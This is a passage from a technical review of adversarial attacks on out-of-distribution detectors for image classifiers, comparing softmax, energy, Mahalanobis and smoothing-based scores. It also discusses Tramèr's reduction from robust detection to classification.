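Finally, the attack has to converge. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this for HALO, their method of training a backbone on attacked ID and OOD images. With the OOD images attacked at 8/255, the AUROC was 80.15% after 5 steps of PGD, 79.59% after 40 and 79.56% after 120, so more steps would hardly have strengthened the attack. They also tried Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. If it had lowered the AUROC more than PGD did, PGD's gradients would have been suspect, but with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the AUROC was 78.39% under Square Attack and 67.93% under PGD.

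These checks show that the search worked for the loss it was given. They can't show that the loss suits the detector.

### Baselines attacked through their own scores

The evidence on logit-based scores is fairly good. Stoica and colleagues attacked other baselines as they did the energy score, targeting each detector's own score and using the same 18-layer ResNets and OOD datasets. The table gives AUROCs in percent at 8/255. GEN is a generalised entropy of the softmax probabilities, and fDBD measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes.

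| Score | CIFAR-10, ID scores lowered | CIFAR-10, OOD scores raised | CIFAR-100, ID scores lowered | CIFAR-100, OOD scores raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 27.89 | 3.76 | 18.46 | 5.73 |
| Energy | 20.79 | 3.24 | 2.11 | 5.23 |
| GEN | 26.04 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 5.87 |
| ODIN | 24.81 | 5.62 | 4.75 | 10.90 |
| fDBD | 35.54 | 17.86 | 11.03 | 11.02 |

On clean images, softmax and energy both reach about 90% for CIFAR-10 under this protocol, judging by the figures of Chen, Yeh and colleagues.

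fDBD does best in three of the four columns, though only just in the last, and loses to softmax in the other. Its lead on CIFAR-10 would also be worth little in practice. When the attacker raised the scores of OOD images, fDBD had an FPR95 of 99.64%, compared with 99.99% for softmax, so both detectors accepted nearly everything. The lead is more useful at 2/255, where fDBD accepted 78.99% of the attacked images and softmax accepted 92.59%.

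It would be a mistake to read fDBD's results as evidence about the Mahalanobis distance. Write $g_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $w_i$ for its row of weights in the last layer. The distance from the features to the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\frac{|g_i - g_j|}{\|w_i - w_j\|_2},$$

which is a gap between two logits on a different scale. It doesn't change when the features move in directions that the last layer ignores, whereas the Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on such directions. Stoica and colleagues did not include Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours or Gram matrices in these tests, so their tables leave open how the three main feature-space scores would have fared.

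### Smoothing a score with noise

Their own detector, ROSS, can take any of these scores as its base. It works as follows:

1. Make 25 copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value.
2. Compute the base score of every copy.
3. Take the median of these scores, $S_{\text{med}}$, and their median absolute deviation, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, which is the median distance of the scores from $S_{\text{med}}$.
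4. If $S_{\text{med}}$ exceeds a limit $S_{95}$, add a bonus that is larger when the scores agree more closely.

The limit $S_{95}$ is the value that 95% of held-out ID images exceed. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the final score is

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right).$$

Suppose five copies score 0.2, 0.75, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, and the limit is 0.6. The median is 0.8, and the median absolute deviation is 0.05 despite the stray 0.2. The final score is 0.6 + 0.2 × (1 + 1) = 1.0. If the deviation were 0.01, the final score would be 1.8.

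The bonus is never negative and applies only above $S_{95}$, so an image's ROSS score exceeds $S_{95}$ exactly when its median score does. If an operator sets the threshold at $S_{95}$, the spread of the scores doesn't affect the decision, and an attacker can ignore it. The clean CIFAR-100 results are consistent with this: average FPR95 was 69.45% for the median alone and 69.48% for ROSS. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 53.79% and 45.77%, which is possible only if the threshold in that test was above $S_{95}$.

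At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ROSS raised the AUROC of the softmax score from 3.76% to 52.65% against an attack that increased the scores of OOD images. Stoica and colleagues attribute such gains partly to a computation that needs no gradients and is therefore "inherently resistant to gradient-based adversarial manipulation", but the softmax score needs no gradients either, and PGD defeats it. Resistance depends on whether the attacker can differentiate the score, which is easy for ROSS. The gradient of the median is the gradient for the copy with the middle score, and the deviation works similarly. Both have kinks where the middle copy changes, but the attacker doesn't need BPDA.

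The protection more plausibly comes from the noise itself. On a CIFAR image, the noise typically has an L2 norm of about 5.5, while a perturbation of up to 8/255 per pixel value has a norm of at most 1.7. The attacker needs a perturbation that still raises the score after noise has moved the image about three times as far. To raise the median score of 25 noisy copies, the perturbation has to work on at least 13 of them.

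The main tables don't show how well an attacker can do this, because PGD there targets the base score of the image without noise. The attack therefore targeted the baselines' own scores, but for ROSS it targeted a related score. The gain of nearly 49 points for softmax is partly due to this difference.

In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the base score gives a precise gradient and that averaging over noise makes it unreliable. They cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues for the view that averaging helps only when the noise is much stronger. Their direct attack on ROSS, with a budget of 4/255 and five noisy copies, left its AUROC about three points higher than the base-score attack did. But an attacker could start from the perturbation that the base-score attack found and keep only the changes that help. A well-run attack on ROSS should therefore do at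 least as much damage, and the three-point gap suggests that the direct search fell short. They also report, without figures, that black-box attacks could not reliably lower the score within 8/255.

More noise also makes the detector worse on clean images. These are AUROCs in percent for ROSS with GEN as its base score, on CIFAR-10 with attacks at 8/255.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean | ID scores lowered | OOD scores raised |
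|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 44.82 | 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 54.90 | 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 56.85 | 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 55.80 | 50.46 |

At the highest noise level, the attack changes little because the detector is already close to chance. The setting of 0.1 is a better compromise, but ROSS still accepts 88% of the attacked OOD images at the usual threshold.

### A softmax attack on relative Mahalanobis

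Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared seven scores on one backbone, including a feature-space score from the Mahalanobis family. They used the same attack for all seven. With $g_k$ for the $K$ logits, it raises or lowers

$$\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{g_k} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k,$$

which is smallest when all the logits are equal and grows as one class pulls away from the rest. Raising it makes an OOD image look confidently classified, and lowering it makes an ID image look uncertain. The figures below are AUROCs in percent at 8/255, averaged over six OOD datasets for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

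| Score | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 83.23 | 69.65 | 74.39 | 59.61 |
| Softmax | 89.87 | 76.80 | 78.52 | 61.82 |
| Energy | 91.12 | 78.17 | 79.96 | 62.66 |

The attack targets the softmax score and uses no class means or covariance, yet it also lowered relative Mahalanobis. When it altered ID images, relative Mahalanobis lost 13.6 points and the softmax score lost 13.1. When it altered OOD images, the losses were 8.8 and 11.4 points, respectively.

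The likely reason is that both scores depend on the same features. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the background distance, so it depends mostly on the directions that separate the classes, which the last layer also uses to compute the logits. If an attack lowers an image's softmax confidence, it probably also moves the features away from the class means. Computing a score from an earlier point in the network gives little protection if the score uses the same information as the logits. Plain Mahalanobis might behave differently, because stray movement in the low-variance directions would help an attacker cause a false alarm but hinder one who wants an OOD image to pass as in-distribution.

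The table isn't a fair ranking, because the attack doesn't suit every score equally well. Lyons Keenan and colleagues warn that it isn't the best attack on relative Mahalanobis and may overstate that score's robustness. They didn't write a better one because this attack had already done substantial damage. It isn't ideal for the energy score either. Shifting all the logits equally changes the energy score, but the attack's objective, like the softmax score, doesn't change.

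The backbone also favours the logit-based scores. HALO training pushes the softmax output towards equal probabilities on a set of OOD images, which is what the softmax and energy scores detect. Relative Mahalanobis was 6.6 points behind softmax before any attack.

In this experiment, the choice of backbone matters much more than the choice of score. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set and ID images under attack, GEN had an AUROC of 0.37% on a network trained with OOD images but without attacked ones, and 66.86% on the HALO backbone. Under the same kind of attack, the best and worst of the seven scores on the HALO backbone differed by only 8.5 points on average.

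### Which scores have met the same attack

The fairest comparison of Mahalanobis and softmax is still the one by Azizmalayeri and colleagues from 2022, who attacked each detector's own score in both directions. On their vision transformer, the two scores had opposite weaknesses, but their AUROCs averaged over the two directions were nearly equal, at 31.0% for softmax and 31.6% for Mahalanobis. Relative Mahalanobis averaged 43.7%. On the adversarially trained backbone, softmax averaged 55.4%, Mahalanobis 57.9% and relative Mahalanobis 60.4%, but relative Mahalanobis came last when both sides were attacked at once.

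Fort also ranked relative Mahalanobis first, but he computed his AUROCs on altered OOD images, and attacks in that direction favour the Mahalanobis scores. His results don't show how the three scores would rank on false alarms.

I found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour, Gram-matrix, softmax and energy scores side by side, each under its own attack. Existing studies each cover some of these scores.

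| Study | Scores tested, out of these five and relative Mahalanobis | Target of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Mahalanobis, Gram, softmax | Features of an ID image, or the detector's own statistics |
| Fort | Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis, softmax | Detection score |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis, softmax | Each detector's own score |
| Lorenz and colleagues | All six, though the Gram result is doubtful | Classifier only |
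| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | Relative Mahalanobis, softmax, energy | Softmax distribution |
| Stoica and colleagues | Softmax, energy | Each detector's own score |
| Borji | Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours, softmax, energy | Correct label, with or without the Mahalanobis distance |

The largest gaps in this comparison are for the nearest-neighbour and Gram-matrix detectors. No study has attacked either detector's own score at a budget of 8/255 on the same backbone as the softmax and energy scores.

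### Why a large gain in detection should meet doubt

Theory also gives reason to doubt that any detector is far more robust than the best classifiers. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust at a budget of $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$. The classifier keeps the detector's accuracy but needs an enormous amount of computation.

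Here a detector is a classifier that may also reject its input. It is robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within $\epsilon$. The new classifier works like this:

1. Run the detector on the possibly attacked image $\hat{x}$. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an image that it accepts, and return the label of that one.

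Suppose the attacker moved a clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. The search always succeeds, because $x$ is within its range and the detector accepts $x$. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat{x}$, so it is at most $\epsilon$ from $x$. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the new classifier labels $\hat{x}$ correctly. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

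Searching every image in that range is computationally infeasible, so nobody can use the construction to build a practical classifier, but it is useful for checking claims about detectors' robustness. It needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. If that is right, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 should be as surprising as a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The argument would be weaker if extra computation at test time could improve robustness, a possibility Tramèr leaves open.

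He applied the check to fourteen published detectors, five of which have come up in earlier sections. For most of them, he had to estimate the claimed robust accuracy by subtracting the false-alarm rate, the share of missed attacks and the classification error from 100%. For JTLA, the multi-layer neighbour detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10, which gives a claimed robust accuracy of at least 56%.

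| Detector | Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy implied by the detector's results (%) | Best classifier then, at half the budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 20/255 | at least 81 | 59 |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10, L2 length 2.7 | at least 43 | 36 |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10, L2 length 4.0 | at least 56 | 10 |
| Odds test | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | at least 66 | 79 |
| LID | MNIST, L2 length 4.2 | at least 99 | 72 |

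For twelve of the fourteen detectors, the results implied a classifier much more robust than the best available. Tramèr treats success against a fixed set of attacks as a claim about all attacks. That is harsher than some of the original papers deserve, but it is the right reading for anyone who cites their results as evidence of robustness.

The odds test passed this check, although an adaptive attack defeats it almost completely. A plausible figure can still be wrong, so the check can raise doubts about a claim but can't confirm it.

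The theorem holds for any detector, whether it reads logits, one hidden layer or all of them. It makes a very large lead for either feature-space or logit-based scores unlikely when the attacker has to both produce a wrong label and evade the detector, though it doesn't rank the two. An attacker can also try to get an OOD image accepted or an ID image rejected, and the theorem covers neither attack. An OOD image has no correct label for the classifier to recover, and Tramèr's definition counts the rejection of an altered ID image as a success for the defence, even though an attacker who wants false alarms is trying to cause that rejection.
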